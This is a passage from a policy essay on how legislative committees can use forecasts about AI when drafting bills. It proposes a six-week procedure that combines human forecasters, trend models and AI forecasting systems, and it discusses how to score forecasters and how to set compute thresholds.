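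Forecasts can also change what happens. Leicht notes the suspicion that prominent AI predictions become self-fulfilling, for example because rivals speed up when they read that others are close to a breakthrough. A warning can have the opposite effect if it leads a legislature to prevent the harm. CBO's practice of assuming current law and adjusting the forecast when the law changes helps with the second case, because a successful bill then doesn't count as a forecasting error. No similar adjustment exists for rivals' reactions.

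Numerical forecasts can give a false sense of precision, for example if a committee treats 23% and 26% as different answers. Usually the committee only needs to know whether a probability is above or below the level at which it would change the bill. But replacing the numbers with words such as "likely" would hide the uncertainty and make the forecasts impossible to score.

Leicht complains about the neglect of forecasts, but some policy professionals defend it, arguing that an hour spent reacting to events is worth ten hours of preparation. Leicht answers that AI can make a proposal obsolete while people are still developing it, and gives compute thresholds as an example. In Leicht's account, advocates failed to allow for the thresholds' growing imprecision, which contributed to the veto of SB 1047. That judgement benefits from hindsight, but it suggests that someone on a committee's staff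 should work out what each forecast means for the wording of the bill.

### A procedure for a committee

A committee could get usable forecasts in about six weeks.

1. In the first week, staff list every number, date and definition in the bill and choose about ten questions whose answers could change it. They write down which answer would lead to which wording before they see any forecasts.
2. In the second week, somebody who did not draft the bill writes the resolution criteria and tries them on last year's data. Two small groups answer differently worded versions, and staff rewrite any question on which the groups' answers differ widely.
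3. In the third week, staff extend the trend for every question that has past data. They also get forecasts from a few AI systems with good records, using models from at least three developers.
4. In the fourth and fifth weeks, at least 20 people forecast each question alone. Some have strong forecasting records and others know the subject. They then read one another's reasons, the trend forecast and the AI forecasts, and revise their answers.
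5. In the sixth week, the committee publishes the questions, the median and range of forecasts, the number of forecasters and any financial interests they have.
6. The forecasters update their answers every three months until the law takes effect, and every year after that.
7. Each January, an office outside the committee publishes the scores of every supplier and of the trend formula.

Combining forecasts from a few good AI systems works better than combining forecasts from many. In Metaculus's summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, while a team of the top ten scored −0.26. People should make their own forecasts before they see the AI systems' forecasts, because otherwise they may copy them.

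A committee with only three days can still get forecasts from trend models and AI systems, but it should then leave itself an easy way to change the rule. It should not change the wording of a question after publishing it. If somebody finds a better wording, the committee can ask it as a separate question alongside the original.

Ten questions are too few to show who is good at forecasting. Suppose one supplier has a 60% chance of being more accurate than another on any given question. Its chance of winning more than half the questions is only 63% with ten independent questions, but about 97% with a hundred. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) suggest that reliable scores can take 100 or more questions, or months of waiting.

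Committees could reach that number sooner by sharing a pool of questions and adding some that resolve within a year. A committee asking whether at least 60 models released by the end of 2028 will exceed 10^26 FLOP could also ask how many released by the end of 2027 will. It would have that answer a year earlier, while there was still time to amend the threshold.
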